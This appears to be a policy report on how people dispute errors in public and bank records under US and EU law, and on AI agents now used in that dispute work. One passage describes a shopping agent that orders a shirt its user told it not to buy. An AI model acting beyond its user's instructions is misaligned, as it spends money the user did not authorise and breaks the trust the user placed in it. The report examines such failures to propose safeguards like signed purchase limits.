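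In a study published in December, the Bipartisan Policy Center recommended that Congress adapt, for the long term, a database that the Social Security Administration has run since 2004 to verify the details of people who register to vote with a Social Security number. The database does not currently check citizenship. The center thinks it could be more accurate than SAVE, but it would need something better than the old citizenship codes to avoid the same mistakes.

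### How E-Verify treats a mismatch

USCIS also runs E-Verify, which employers use to check whether new employees may work in the United States. If a worker's details do not match federal records, she receives a "tentative nonconfirmation", which she can contest. The result becomes final if she does not contest it or if she loses, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics*. The employer may not fire her because of the mismatch while her case is open.

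The government reports that E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than two in 1,000 applicants. That is up to 50 times the rate for voters, which is 40 in a million, but E-Verify's flags may be about as reliable as SAVE's. In the 2012 financial year, E-Verify immediately confirmed nearly 99 percent of workers, so slightly more than 1 percent got some other result. If that share is still similar, fewer than one in five of those results would be wrong, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different years.

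The main difference is what happens to the person during the dispute. A worker with a false mismatch keeps her job, and her employer still gets the work it pays for. A voter in Missouri could lose her eligibility before anyone checked the result. Texas lets flagged voters stay on the roll at first, but the 30 days they have to prove citizenship may not be long enough to get a passport.

E-Verify also counts a worker's silence against her, but her silence is probably better evidence than a voter's. Her employer sees her at work and can make sure she knows about the mismatch, and she could lose her job if she ignores it. An election office that sends one letter cannot tell whether the voter chose not to answer or never opened it.

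## The European right to correction and identity fields that cannot hold the truth

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people in the European Union dispute almost any record about them, whether a bank, a shop or a government office holds it. It also limits what the holder may do with a contested entry until someone has checked whether it is right. American credit bureaus face no comparable limit.

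### What happens to a contested entry

Suppose the caller from Mill Street lives in Ireland and asks the benefits office to correct her address. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, whether the address is accurate depends on what the office uses it for. 14 Mill Street is the wrong place to send her next letter, but it is an accurate record of where the office sent the last one, and the office may need to keep that record to explain why it got no reply. According to the ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected*, an organisation that has corrected a mistake could similarly argue that its record of the mistake is accurate, and keep it alongside the correct data.

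Article 16 entitles her to have an inaccurate entry corrected "without undue delay", according to *Rights of the data subject*, a copy of the rules from the Luxembourg regulator, CNPD. She can also have an incomplete entry completed, for example by adding a statement of her own.

While the office checks her address, she can use Article 18 to limit the office to storing it. The office may then use the address in other ways only with her consent, for a legal claim, to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. The restriction lasts as long as the office needs to verify the address, and the office must tell her before lifting it. It would generally need her permission even to delete the address, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)*.

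An agent that followed this rule would not send another letter to Mill Street or replace that address with the new one. *Recital 67* of the Regulation's preamble, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, suggests moving a contested entry to another system or hiding it from users. In an automated database, software should block further use of the entry and changes to it, and the system should clearly show that the entry is restricted. The block matters more than the notice because an AI agent may ignore a notice but cannot act on an address that its lookup does not return.

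Article 18 has two weaknesses as an interim measure. The caller has to ask for it, and few people know that they can, so the agent would need to offer it. It also sets aside the entry without reversing decisions the office has already based on it, so it does not restart the payment that the office suspended when its letter went unanswered. If the office's software blocks payments to anyone without a usable address, restricting the entry could even prolong the suspension. The American rule on disputed bank payments, by contrast, gives the customer her money back without changing the log.

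Once the office corrects or restricts the address, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the old one to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Recipients should therefore hear about the dispute while it is still open. If she asks, the office must also tell her who they are. An agent can do either only if the office has logged where it sent the address.

Under Article 12, if she makes her request on 2 March, the office must tell her by 2 April what it has done, or explain why it needs up to two more months. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. It may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. It may charge for a request or refuse it if it can prove that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive, which can include a repeated request.

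Even a month is a long time to go without benefits, so a deadline of one or three months makes sense only if the office protects her in the meantime.

### A refugee registered under the wrong gender

In March 2025, the EU's highest court applied the right to correction to a transgender man from Iran, identified as VP (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR and transgender identity*, 2025). Hungary had recognised him as a refugee in 2014 because of his transgender identity. He had submitted certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology stating that he was born female and that his gender identity was male, but the asylum authority registered him as female.

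In 2022 he asked the authority to correct the entry, relying on the same certificates. It refused because he had not proved he had undergone gender reassignment surgery. The authority already had evidence against its entry, because it had granted him asylum on the basis of those certificates. He sued, and the Budapest High Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. Lawyers know the case as *Deldits*, a fictitious name.

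The Court of Justice held that an authority must correct gender data in a public register if the data are inaccurate for the register's purpose. It left the Hungarian court to determine that purpose, but said that if Hungary collected the data to identify VP, the data would appear to refer to his lived gender identity, not the one assigned at birth.

Hungary had no procedure for legally recognising a transgender person's gender. The CJEU held that a state cannot use this lack of a procedure to limit the right to correction. *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), published by the EU's fundamental-rights agency (FRA), explains the court's reasoning that a national law is in principle incompatible with EU law if it stops someone from meeting a condition for a right that EU law protects. HMRC also set a condition people could not meet when it asked parents who had never left Britain for their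 return tickets.

The court allowed authorities to ask for relevant, sufficient and reasonable evidence that an entry is wrong, but they may never require proof of surgery. The court found that such a demand undermines the rights to physical integrity and private life, and that a reliable register doesn't need it, since a medical certificate can be enough. The burden of proof may therefore stay with the person, but there are limits on what proof the institution can demand.

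The judgment does not settle whether someone without a medical certificate could succeed, or what happens if a register's purpose is to record sex at birth. The second question soon came before the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. A transgender woman asked to be listed as "female" in the national address register. The Kúria refused, according to *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (2026) by Szabó, who advised the woman's lawyer.

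The Kúria reasoned that the address register copies its "sex" field from the birth register, which records biological sex at birth. It concluded that the entry was therefore correct, and that the GDPR did not oblige the authority to add a new kind of data or give the field a different meaning. The asylum register in *Deldits* differed because it was not a copy.

Szabó objects that officials use the address register to identify people in everyday dealings, so an entry that doesn't match how someone lives defeats the register's purpose. He has the better argument under the test in *Deldits*, which depends on what a register is for. If copying a value also copied its original purpose, any institution could avoid correcting an entry by showing that it had copied the entry accurately. The Kúria does have a practical concern, because if two state registers gave different values for "sex", a clerk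 or an agent comparing them would find a mismatch. The state could prevent this by labelling one field "sex at birth" and the other "current gender", but the Kúria held that only the legislature could authorise such a change.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's later *Judgment of the Court in Case C-43/24* (2026) concerns a Bulgarian transgender woman living in Italy who asked to change her civil-status data, which Bulgarian law did not allow. It holds that a state must let citizens who have moved within the EU amend their gender data, partly because a document that doesn't match its holder forces that person to dispel doubts about their identity at every check. The ruling rests on freedom of movement, so it does not directly help someone who has never left Hungary.

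### A statement that travels with the record

The American Privacy Act of 1974 lets people dispute records held by federal agencies, but it covers only citizens and permanent residents, according to the Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974*. A separate statute covers credit reports.

Suppose a veteran tells a federal agency that her file gives the wrong dates of service. The agency must acknowledge her request in writing within 10 business days. It must then promptly correct the dates or tell her why it refuses and which official can review the refusal. The review should take no more than 30 business days, though the head of the agency can extend this for good cause. If the reviewer also refuses, the veteran can file a short statement of disagreement. She can also sue, and the court will decide the question afresh.

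From then on, whenever the agency shares her file, it must mark the disputed dates and include her statement. It may add its own reasons. It must also tell earlier recipients about a correction or note of dispute if it logged the disclosure to them. It generally must log disclosures outside the agency.

| | GDPR | Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | One month, or three in complex cases | 10 business days to acknowledge, then "promptly" |
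| Use of the entry during the dispute | Storage only, if the person asks, with exceptions | No general duty to stop |
| After a refusal | Complaint to a regulator or a court | Internal review, statement of disagreement, court |
| Earlier recipients | Told of corrections and restrictions, unless this is impossible or disproportionate | Told of corrections and dispute notes, if the agency logged the disclosure |

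A statement of disagreement works best when the disputed entry is an opinion rather than a fact. In a case described in the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), a man wanted the government's personnel office to remove a referee's opinion from his file. An appeals court held in 2004 that the office could keep it, because he was free to add material disputing it. A future employer could then read both the opinion and his response. A statement is less useful for a wrong date, because a reader who sees two dates still doesn't know which is true.

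The Act offers stronger protection when an agency finds a discrepancy by comparing databases. Before the agency stops or reduces someone's federal benefits because of a match, it must normally verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it, usually 30 days. For income, verification can include confirming that the person actually had the money and when. Neither HMRC's first rollout nor Robodebt would have met these requirements.

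The rule has exceptions. An agency may skip the independent check, but must still give notice, if its data board is highly confident in certain simple information about benefits. It may act sooner if it sees a threat to public health or safety. Some comparisons, including several that use tax data, fall outside the rule.

### Why known errors stay in databases

Both laws depend largely on people noticing errors and complaining. Someone may never see the record that lost her a job, or may find that correcting it takes more effort than the job is worth. An official who notices the error may have no procedure for correcting it and may not know who holds copies. A company that sells the data may gain little from checking it again.

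These problems combine in criminal records. A court may update its file while a background-check company goes on selling an older copy, and an employer may reject an applicant without checking whether the two match. The Appeal, a criminal justice news site, describes a man named Taylor who pleaded guilty to a crime and spent 30 days in jail. Under his plea deal, the offence would become a misdemeanour if he completed three years of probation, which he did. Six years after his plea, a background-check company called Inflection Risk Solutions wrongly reported him as a violent criminal. When he saw the errors, he requested a report on his wife, who had been convicted on the same charge.

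The Privacy Act would not have helped him against a private company. Even within the government, agencies whose main work is enforcing criminal law can exempt their files on offenders and investigations from the right to amendment.

Freilich (2024), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that governments retract false records, as scientific journals retract papers they know to be wrong. Unlike a deletion, a retraction leaves a notice in place of the error. If an agency only deletes a false conviction, anyone with an old copy has nothing to check it against, and the agency may accept the same conviction again in the next batch of data, much as deleted debts can return to a credit report. A retraction would let software recognise the conviction and reject it. But employers should not see the notice, since some would hold even a withdrawn conviction against an applicant.

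### When no valid value is true

These procedures all assume that someone could enter the correct value if they knew it. Sometimes the database will not accept it.

Janice Keihanaikukauakahihuliheekahaunaele, who lives in Hawaii, has a surname of 35 letters. The state's driving licence didn't have room for it, so officials dropped the last letter and left out her first name. She and the officials agreed on what her name was. After she took her story to the press in 2013, the state enlarged the field.

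Other forms require a part of a name that the person does not have. The American visa application asks for a surname and a given name, but some people have only one name. If a passport shows no given name, the applicant enters "FNU", short for "first name unknown". This is false, because the person has no first name. The placeholder can then pass from the visa to a licence or bank account, where clerks mistake it for the person's name.

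Birth dates cause a similar problem. Many of the young Sudanese refugees known as the Lost Boys, whom the United States took in from around 2000, did not know when they were born. Officials estimated the year and entered 1 January. A database that requires a day and a month cannot record that both are unknown.

A correction can only replace one value that a field accepts with another. If the field does not accept the true value, every possible correction is false, no matter how good the person's evidence is or who decides the dispute. An agent that responds to an error message by trying the nearest accepted value is inventing information.

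A value invented to fill a name field can do more harm than the original error, because it looks valid. Suppose a woman's only name is Suryani. One agent enters her as "Fnu Suryani", another as "Suryani Suryani" and a third as "Suryani Unknown". Each entry is valid in its own database, but software that compares the three may treat them as different people. If she then gives her real name, an agent may notice the mismatch and suspect her of being an impostor.

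Invented birthdays have the opposite effect, because they make different people look alike. Twenty people with the same name and year of birth form 190 pairs. If their birthdays were spread evenly over the year, an average of about 0.5 pairs (190 ÷ 365) would share a birthday. If officials give all 20 the birthday 1 January, all 190 pairs match. A lookup by name and date of birth will then find 20 people instead of one.

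The invented date also makes people older on record than they are. A girl born in October whose record says 1 January of the same year will turn 18 in the database nine months early, and could lose protection or benefits meant for children. The agent that entered the date could not have told later users that only the year was reliable unless the database had a place to record this.

A second field could solve this by recording that the year is an estimate and the day is unknown. Matching software could then ignore the day, and a clerk deciding whether someone is a child would know to look for other evidence. Until the database has such a field, the agent should tell the person that no available entry is correct, attach a statement and report the problem to whoever maintains the database. Passing the case to a clerk who uses the same form will not help. If the form requires a date, the one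 on the person's passport may cause the fewest mismatches, but the agent should record that it is a placeholder.

### Living people recorded as dead

A date-of-death field can hold the truth about a living person if it is left blank. But the US Social Security Administration mistakenly fills it in for thousands of people a year, and other institutions act on the error.

The auditors counted 12,504 such errors among the deaths recorded in 2025, more than the agency usually reports. In CBS News' *What Social Security says to do if you're incorrectly listed as dead*, the agency puts the number at fewer than 10,000 a year, out of more than three million death reports. The Social Security Advisory Board puts it at about 8,000. An older audit found that the agency had listed 36,657 living people as dead between May 2007 and April 2010, or about 12,200 a year, according to Smithsonian Magazine's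 *About 12,200 People Are Erroneously Declared Dead Every Year*. These counts can include only errors that somebody noticed, though most of the people affected probably do notice, because their money stops.

The number could rise. In October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death, using its own systems and State Department data. Its *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) gives no error rate for them. Many of these additions may be much less likely to be wrong than an ordinary death report, for example if the people would now be 120. But an error rate of only one in 10,000 would still mean 1,700 living people recorded as dead. The agency also used SAVE to fill in missing citizenship details in about 25 million records. Since SAVE checks the agency's files first, agreement between the two is now weaker evidence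 that either is right.

A false death record usually starts with a report from someone the Social Security Administration trusts. Most death reports come from funeral homes, relatives and friends. The agency treats these as already verified and posts them immediately, according to a 2008 audit quoted in its *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025). This makes sense for the great majority of reports, which are true, and it quickly stops payments to the dead. But when a report is false, the first independent check may come when the living person complains.

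By then the entry may have reached banks and credit bureaus. Darby Nye, a retired man in Virginia, discovered the problem when a pharmacy declined his purchase. His bank told him the Social Security Administration had reported him dead, he recalls in NBC Washington's *Thousands of People Mistakenly Declared Dead Every Year*. His wife had started receiving condolences from federal agencies. People wrongly listed as dead may face foreclosure, according to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*.

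A customer's phone call about a declined card is at least some evidence that he is alive, and the bank could check for itself by confirming his identity at a branch. But a bank that treats the federal file as conclusive will send him to the agency and block access to his money while he waits for an answer.

The Social Security Administration requires an in-person interview before it reverses a mistaken death entry, and the people who most need their benefits may be unable to attend. Adrienne Wells-Chapman of Atlanta learned that the agency had declared her dead and cut off her benefits while she was in hospital recovering from heart failure, according to WSB-TV's *Atlanta woman says Social Security Administration mistakenly declared her dead* (2026). The error can also stop someone's Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, according to Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social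 Security Thinks You're Dead?* A hospital could vouch for a patient in her position, and a video call might replace the in-person interview. The agency could restore payments on that evidence and inspect her documents later, since wrongly paying a month's benefit would do far less harm than a missed treatment.

After correcting the entry, the agency can give the person a letter to show to banks and other organisations. The person then has to find each organisation that acted on the error and persuade it to undo what it did. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the institution that spread the error would have to notify those organisations of the correction.

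In April 2025, the Social Security Administration deliberately recorded more than 6,300 living immigrants as dead to push them to leave the country, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* (2025). The immigrants had received Social Security numbers so that they could work while they held temporary permission to stay, but the government had revoked their legal status. A White House official told Axios that they were on the FBI's terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025) reports that agency officials worried the government would record people as dead by mistake.

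Even if the official was right about every one of them, that didn't make them dead. The agency entered dates of death to make their numbers unusable. This was a deliberate version of the mistake an agent makes when it picks a valid value that isn't true. CBS News reported that the agency also renamed the death file the "ineligible master file". Its own staff might have understood from the new name that some of the people were alive, but a bank that read a date of death in its copy would still have treated the customer as dead. With a separate field for people who had lost permission to work, the agency could have told employers what they needed to know without telling banks something false.

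The usual check would also have failed, because an immigrant who took her passport to a Social Security office would have proved only that she was alive, which the agency already knew. If she had only temporary permission to stay, she also had no right to request a correction under the Privacy Act, because she was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

An automated check could have flagged the entries. More than 6,000 carried the same date of death, 8 April, and lacked the usual verification details, according to the Berwyn Group's *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions*. The company, which analyses death data for clients, later found that the agency appeared to have reversed these entries. Any bank that had copied the April file would have needed to load the reversal and review each account it had frozen or closed in between.

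## AI agents that handle disputes for banks and public offices

By late 2026, banks could buy AI agents that recommend how to settle a customer's dispute, and public offices were using automated assistants to handle millions of calls. Most of these tools give information or suggest an outcome and leave it to an employee to correct a disputed record. This limits the harm an agent can do by changing a record wrongly. But it doesn't help someone whose dispute never reaches an employee, or reaches one who accepts the agent's suggestion without checking it.

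### Recommending the outcome of a bank dispute

ServiceNow, an American software company, offers banks AI agents for disputes over ACH payments, the transfers that carry most American wages, bills and direct debits. ServiceNow's *Resolve ACH disputes with AI agents* (2026) explains that the agents start work when a bank employee takes on a case. One agent rates the merchant that took the money. Another checks the dispute against the rules of Nacha, which governs the ACH network. A third recommends denying the claim, returning the payment, or following up with the bank that requested it.

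According to ServiceNow's *Review ACH dispute return recommendation* (2026), the third agent looks at past disputes over similar amounts and uses fixed rules when it has little data. But if a customer denies making a $400 payment, how the bank settled other disputes over about $400 is weak evidence of whether she is telling the truth. Her own payment history would be better evidence, and American banks often have to check such records before they deny a claim.

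Past decisions can also be wrong, and an agent that learns from them may repeat the error more often than the staff did. Suppose that 65 of every 100 customers who dispute a payment of about $400 are right. Staff refund 40 of them but wrongly deny the other 25, and they correctly deny the 35 false claims. Denial is then the most common outcome. If the agent always recommends the most common outcome, and staff accept its advice in 80 cases and decide the other 20 as before, the results are much worse:

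| Invented figures, per 100 disputes | Staff alone | Staff with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 60 | 92 |
| Wrongly denied | 25 | 57 |

The next time the agent reviews past cases, it will find that the bank denied 92 percent of similar claims. That looks like stronger support for denial, although nobody has gathered new evidence. The effect in a real bank could be much smaller, because the agent also uses the results of the first two checks and ServiceNow's instructions don't explain how it weighs past cases. But some of the effect will remain as long as the agent treats every past decision as correct.

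An agent trained on a bank's past decisions can learn from wrongful denials even if the bank leaves out the decisions it later reversed. When a wrongly denied customer gives up, the case looks the same as a correct denial. Only an independent check of a random sample of denied claims would find such errors. The bank should also keep decisions that followed an agent's advice separate from those that staff made unaided, so that the agent does not learn from its own recommendations.

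The agent that rates merchants can mistake a lack of information for evidence against them. ServiceNow's *Merchant analysis with AI agent* (2026) says that the agent searches the web for ratings and reviews, and classes a merchant as "not credible" if it finds nothing. A window cleaner who gets all his work by word of mouth would fail this test, and so might a shop that appears on bank statements under its parent company's name. HMRC made a similar mistake when it treated a missing record of a return flight as evidence that a family had emigrated.

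A false rating of this kind probably favours the customer over a merchant who may not know the rating exists. A good rating can mislead in the other direction, because a thief can spend stolen money at a well-known shop. The agent also reviews earlier disputes about the merchant. These are more useful, because a pattern of separate complaints makes the next one more believable. But the agent should count all the complaints, not only those the bank upheld. Otherwise a dishonest company could keep a clean record because the bank had wrongly denied earlier claims.

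### What the bank employee sees

The employee reviewing the case sees a card with the recommended outcome and a reason for it. She can apply the recommendation or ask a follow-up question. Under ServiceNow's instructions, follow-up questions are only for employees who are unsure about the analysis and want to verify it. If she asks one, the software displays the analysis in a side panel. If she applies the recommendation, the software copies the outcome and the reason into the case file and closes the task. If she disagrees, she has to give a valid reason before the case can move on.

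An employee can therefore accept the agent's advice with one click but has to explain herself if she rejects it. A bank has good reason to ask why she rejected the advice, since she might be careless or doing a friend a favour. But it has at least as much reason to ask why she denied a claim. If she accepts the advice with one click, the file contains a reason the agent wrote, and an auditor can't tell whether she looked at any evidence.

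The bank could measure how much its staff rely on the agent by hiding the agent's recommendation in a random sample of cases until they have made their own decision. If staff deny 60 percent of claims without the advice and 92 percent with it, the human review is a weak check on the agent. ServiceNow's instructions describe how the product should work but include no results, so readers can't tell from them how often employees accept the advice or how often it is right.

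### Calling Social Security about an error

Public offices in the United States and Britain have tools at several stages of development:

| Tool | Stage | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security's phone chatbot | In use | Answer 74 common questions |
| US tax chatbot for debts | In use | Give preprogrammed answers and take one-off payments |
| US tax voice bot for debts | In use | Set up payment plans and take payments |
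| US tax agents for case files | Rollout announced in November 2025 | Summarise and search cases |
| GOV.UK assistant | Announced in January 2026, with a pilot due later that year | Guide people through public services |

Someone whom the Social Security Administration has wrongly listed as dead may well start by calling its national number. The chatbot there answers general questions, and other automated services confirm benefits, report the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors mention no automated service for disputing a record, so a caller with a dispute has to reach an employee, which can take persistence. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a man who called with a specific question about overpayments and got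 canned answers before he reached a person. AARP, which represents older Americans, suggests saying "agent" to get past the bot.

In the year to September 2025, Social Security Administration employees answered 9.3 million calls directly and spoke to another 23.8 million callers by calling them back. That is about half of the 68 million callers the agency says it served, and automation handled the rest. Another 25 million calls ended without service, for example because the caller hung up or all the lines were busy. The agency cancels any callback it hasn't made by the end of the day. In October 2026 it reported that call routing and voice recognition were handling 40 percent of calls, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

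A call handled by automation may still leave the caller's problem unsolved. In a July 2025 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), senators asked the agency how the chatbot determines that it has answered a caller's question before it hangs up. About 87 percent of callers who responded to the agency's survey said that the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but the survey is offered only to people who spoke to an employee, so it leaves out callers who dealt only with automation. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated calls. It could search them for callers who said that something in their file was wrong, then phone a sample to find out what happened next.

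The published waiting times are also hard to interpret. The agency reported an average wait of seven minutes for September 2025, but it counted anyone who accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. The Social Security Administration (2026) gives an average of 0.6 minutes for July 2026, which may be a poor measure of how soon a caller speaks to someone if the agency still counts callbacks this way.

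The auditors found the published figures accurate by the agency's own definitions. According to the campaign group Social Security Works (*Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage*, 2026), the Washington Post later reported that an inspector general's report on phone waits had changed after the agency reviewed it. Agencies normally see audits in draft, so a change is not in itself improper.

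The person who answers may not be able to settle the dispute either. The agency has moved staff from local offices to the phones with only a few hours of training, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a Washington research institute. MeriTalk reports that staff can now ask questions of a chatbot that searches the agency's policies and links to the original text. An employee could use it to find the procedure for removing a false date of death, but she can't use it to check whether the caller is the person in the file.

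Social Security has gone further in automating decisions. Its software has processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims from application to decision, and the agency is extending it to some retirement claims, according to GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*. A wrong date of birth could lead to a wrong decision before any employee saw the claim. The agency says its recent clean-up corrected the records of nearly 15 percent of active Social Security numbers, so mistakes and gaps in its files were common.

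Brian Peltier, the agency's chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for use in its work but "can do things that you may not expect". He recommended continuous testing and sampling after launch. For disputes, the agency would need to sample abandoned calls and applications as well as completed cases, because completed cases leave out people who gave up.

### Paying a tax debt or disputing it

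The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, has a chatbot for people who owe tax or have not filed a return. It uses preprogrammed answers rather than generative AI. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reports that when auditors typed in 53 terms, the chatbot failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of them and sometimes replied with computer code. The IRS says it has since corrected these answers.

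The IRS's voice bot also lets taxpayers set up a payment plan or pay a debt once they have proved who they are. Both actions assume that the taxpayer owes the money, and the audit mentions no option to say that they don't. A worried caller who can't reach an employee might agree to pay a debt that isn't theirs because the bot can't help with anything else. The auditors did not test the voice bots, so they have no figures on how often this happens. The IRS could reduce the risk by having the bot ask whether the caller agrees with the debt before it offers a plan.

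Taxpayers can also chat online with an employee, who can look up and act on their account once the taxpayer has verified their identity. In 2023 and 2024, 54 percent of these chats went unresolved. About 137,000 people left before they reached an employee, 127,000 chats disconnected, and employees told another 81,000 people to phone instead. These numbers are rough. For example, one report showed an employee working on 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three.

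The true share of unresolved disputes could be higher, because the IRS also counts a chat as resolved if the employee refers the taxpayer to another department. Staff had no way to record why they told someone to phone, so the IRS doesn't know how many of these people were disputing a debt. The chatbot asks users whether the information was helpful, but IRS officials told the auditors that nobody collects or reviews the answers.

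People who phone the IRS may not get through. *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) reports that during the 2026 tax season, callers got through 59 percent of the time on the main account lines, 34 percent on the compliance lines and 19 percent on the line for victims of identity theft. More than 500,000 identity theft victims face an average wait of about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases. These victims often have good reason to say that a record describes someone else's actions, but they are the least likely of these callers to get through.

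Escalating every identity-theft dispute to this IRS line would be a sensible rule for an agent, but most callers would still get no help. A 20-month wait is long enough to change which response is best. If the IRS can't shorten the queue, it needs an interim measure, such as pausing collection of the disputed debt.

In November 2025 the IRS began introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in its legal department, its Appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people who have problems with the IRS, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). The agents search and summarise case files. According to Briefly's *IRS deploys AI agents*, Salesforce says that people review the agents' work and that the agents can't make final decisions or pay out money.

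Such an agent can still influence the result. If a taxpayer encloses a receipt with an appeal and the agent's summary leaves it out, an official who reads only the summary will think there is no evidence. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested did badly when they had to rely on a false report of a document, and a busy official might too. The summary should list every document the taxpayer sent and link each statement to its source, as Social Security's policy tool does for its answers.

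The IRS is likely to give AI more work. Its AI strategy was on hold when the auditors reported in June 2026, but by October its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS", according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). The agency had cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, and 4,000 new hires in 2026 left the size of its workforce mostly unchanged.

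### The GOV.UK assistant

The British government is working with Anthropic on an assistant for GOV.UK, its website for public services. Anthropic describes it as an agent that guides people through government processes. It will run on Claude and start by helping people find work, get training and understand what support they can receive. Using it will be optional, and the partners expected a pilot to begin later in 2026, according to Futurescot. The announced tasks do not include correcting a department's records, and Anthropic's description does not cover how the assistant would respond if a user said a record was wrong.

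According to HTN (2026), the assistant will also remember earlier conversations, so that people can continue where they left off, and users will control what it remembers. They will be able to remove a mistake directly from the assistant's memory, but not from the files of the office that pays their benefits. If a job seeker tells the assistant that she has moved, she may reasonably think she has told the government, when the benefits office still has her old address. The assistant should tell her that it has changed only its own notes, and direct her to the office that can correct the record.

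### When a customer's own agent buys something

Disputes become harder to settle when the customer also uses an agent. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's log shows an order from the customer's account, the payment company's log shows the charge, and the agent provider's log shows the instruction not to buy. All three logs are accurate, but nothing connects the instruction to the order.

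The shop accepted the order because the agent had a valid access token, a piece of data that lets a program use someone's account. The customer may have approved that access weeks earlier. The token shows that the agent could use the account but not what the customer asked it to do that day. A bank's record of a correct password has the same limitation.

Luitel proposes that the agent provider turn each customer's request into limits that other companies' software can read, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The customer approves the limits, and the provider signs a record of them that also identifies the account, the agent and the task. Every request the agent makes includes a reference number for the task. At checkout, the shop's software compares the order with the signed limits and blocks the order if the limits forbid purchases. Each company keeps a log in which any later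 change can be detected, and the customer gets a receipt in plain language.

This would prevent the purchase of the shirt and help settle a dispute about it. It would also protect shops from customers who told an agent to buy something and later denied it. The weak point is how the customer's words are translated into limits. People may approve the limits without reading them, as they do with terms and conditions, and the provider has an interest in showing that its agent obeyed. Keeping the original request alongside the limits would let an investigator compare the two.

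Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the limits a customer has approved, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss when something goes wrong or how long companies must keep those records. Refund rules usually depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, so someone would still have to decide whether a customer who gave an agent access to her account had authorised everything it bought.

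US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would require certain online platforms to let users delegate their access to an agent and to make their systems compatible with registered agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would owe users duties over privacy, security and data use, which no contract could waive.

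The bill would also generally require these agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It directs NIST, the government's standards institute, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user has given an agent authority. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's request to the final purchase, so the three logs for the shirt might remain unconnected. NIST's draft plan from February 2026 starts with agents that work inside a single organisation and leaves consumers' agents for later. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is the official text of the bill as introduced. Unless both houses pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again.

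The same problem will affect public records. If an agent asks a benefits office to change someone's address, the office needs to know that the person asked for this particular change. A signed instruction would show that the person asked for it, but not that they had moved.

### Callers who lie about who they are

The more an institution's agent can change, the more an impostor can gain by fooling it. Social Security's phone staff did not properly verify the identity of 25,638 callers who asked to change the bank account that received their benefits, and the agency misdirected an estimated $2.2 million in payments, according to NTD's *Social Security Misdirected an Estimated $2.2 Million in Benefit Payments, Audit Reveals*. After a warning from its inspector general in March 2025, the agency strengthened its identity checks and limited changes by phone. From 14 April, it directed people to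 their online account or a local office instead.

An AI agent with the same permission as these employees would face the same callers, and probably more of them. An impostor who gets past the questions once in 50 attempts needs 50 calls on average. Those calls would take days with human staff, but a program could make them all to an automated line in an afternoon and target a different person each time. Software would therefore have to count failed attempts across the whole system as well as for each account.

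The new rule is safer but is harder on people who can't use the website or travel. The agency could instead accept the request by phone and keep paying into the old account until the person confirmed the change another way. It would also send a notice to the phone number and address already on file, so the real claimant could object. This would not work for someone whose old account is closed or whose former partner controls it, so an employee would have to handle those cases.

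### What an agent could change alone

How much proof a correction needs depends mainly on who knows the fact, who would be harmed by a mistake, and whether anyone would notice in time to reverse it. A customer knows best which language she prefers and where she lives, but an impostor would gain much more from changing her address than from changing her language preference. The table gives one way to divide the work.

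| What the person says | What the agent could do at once | What should happen before a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| "I want letters in Spanish" | Make the change | Nothing more |
| "I have moved" | Stop letters to the old address | A code sent to a phone already on file, and a notice to the old contact details |
| "My date of birth is wrong" | Mark the entry as contested | A match with a birth certificate or passport |
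| "Pay my benefits into another account" | Record the request | Strong proof of identity and confirmation through a second channel |
| "I didn't make that payment" | Block further payments and open a claim | A decision by an employee if the bank intends to deny it |
| "I don't owe that debt" | Pause collection and gather evidence | A decision by an employee who can check independent records |
| "I'm not dead" | Warn users of the record and ask for proof of identity | A decision by an employee, followed by notice to everyone who received the error |

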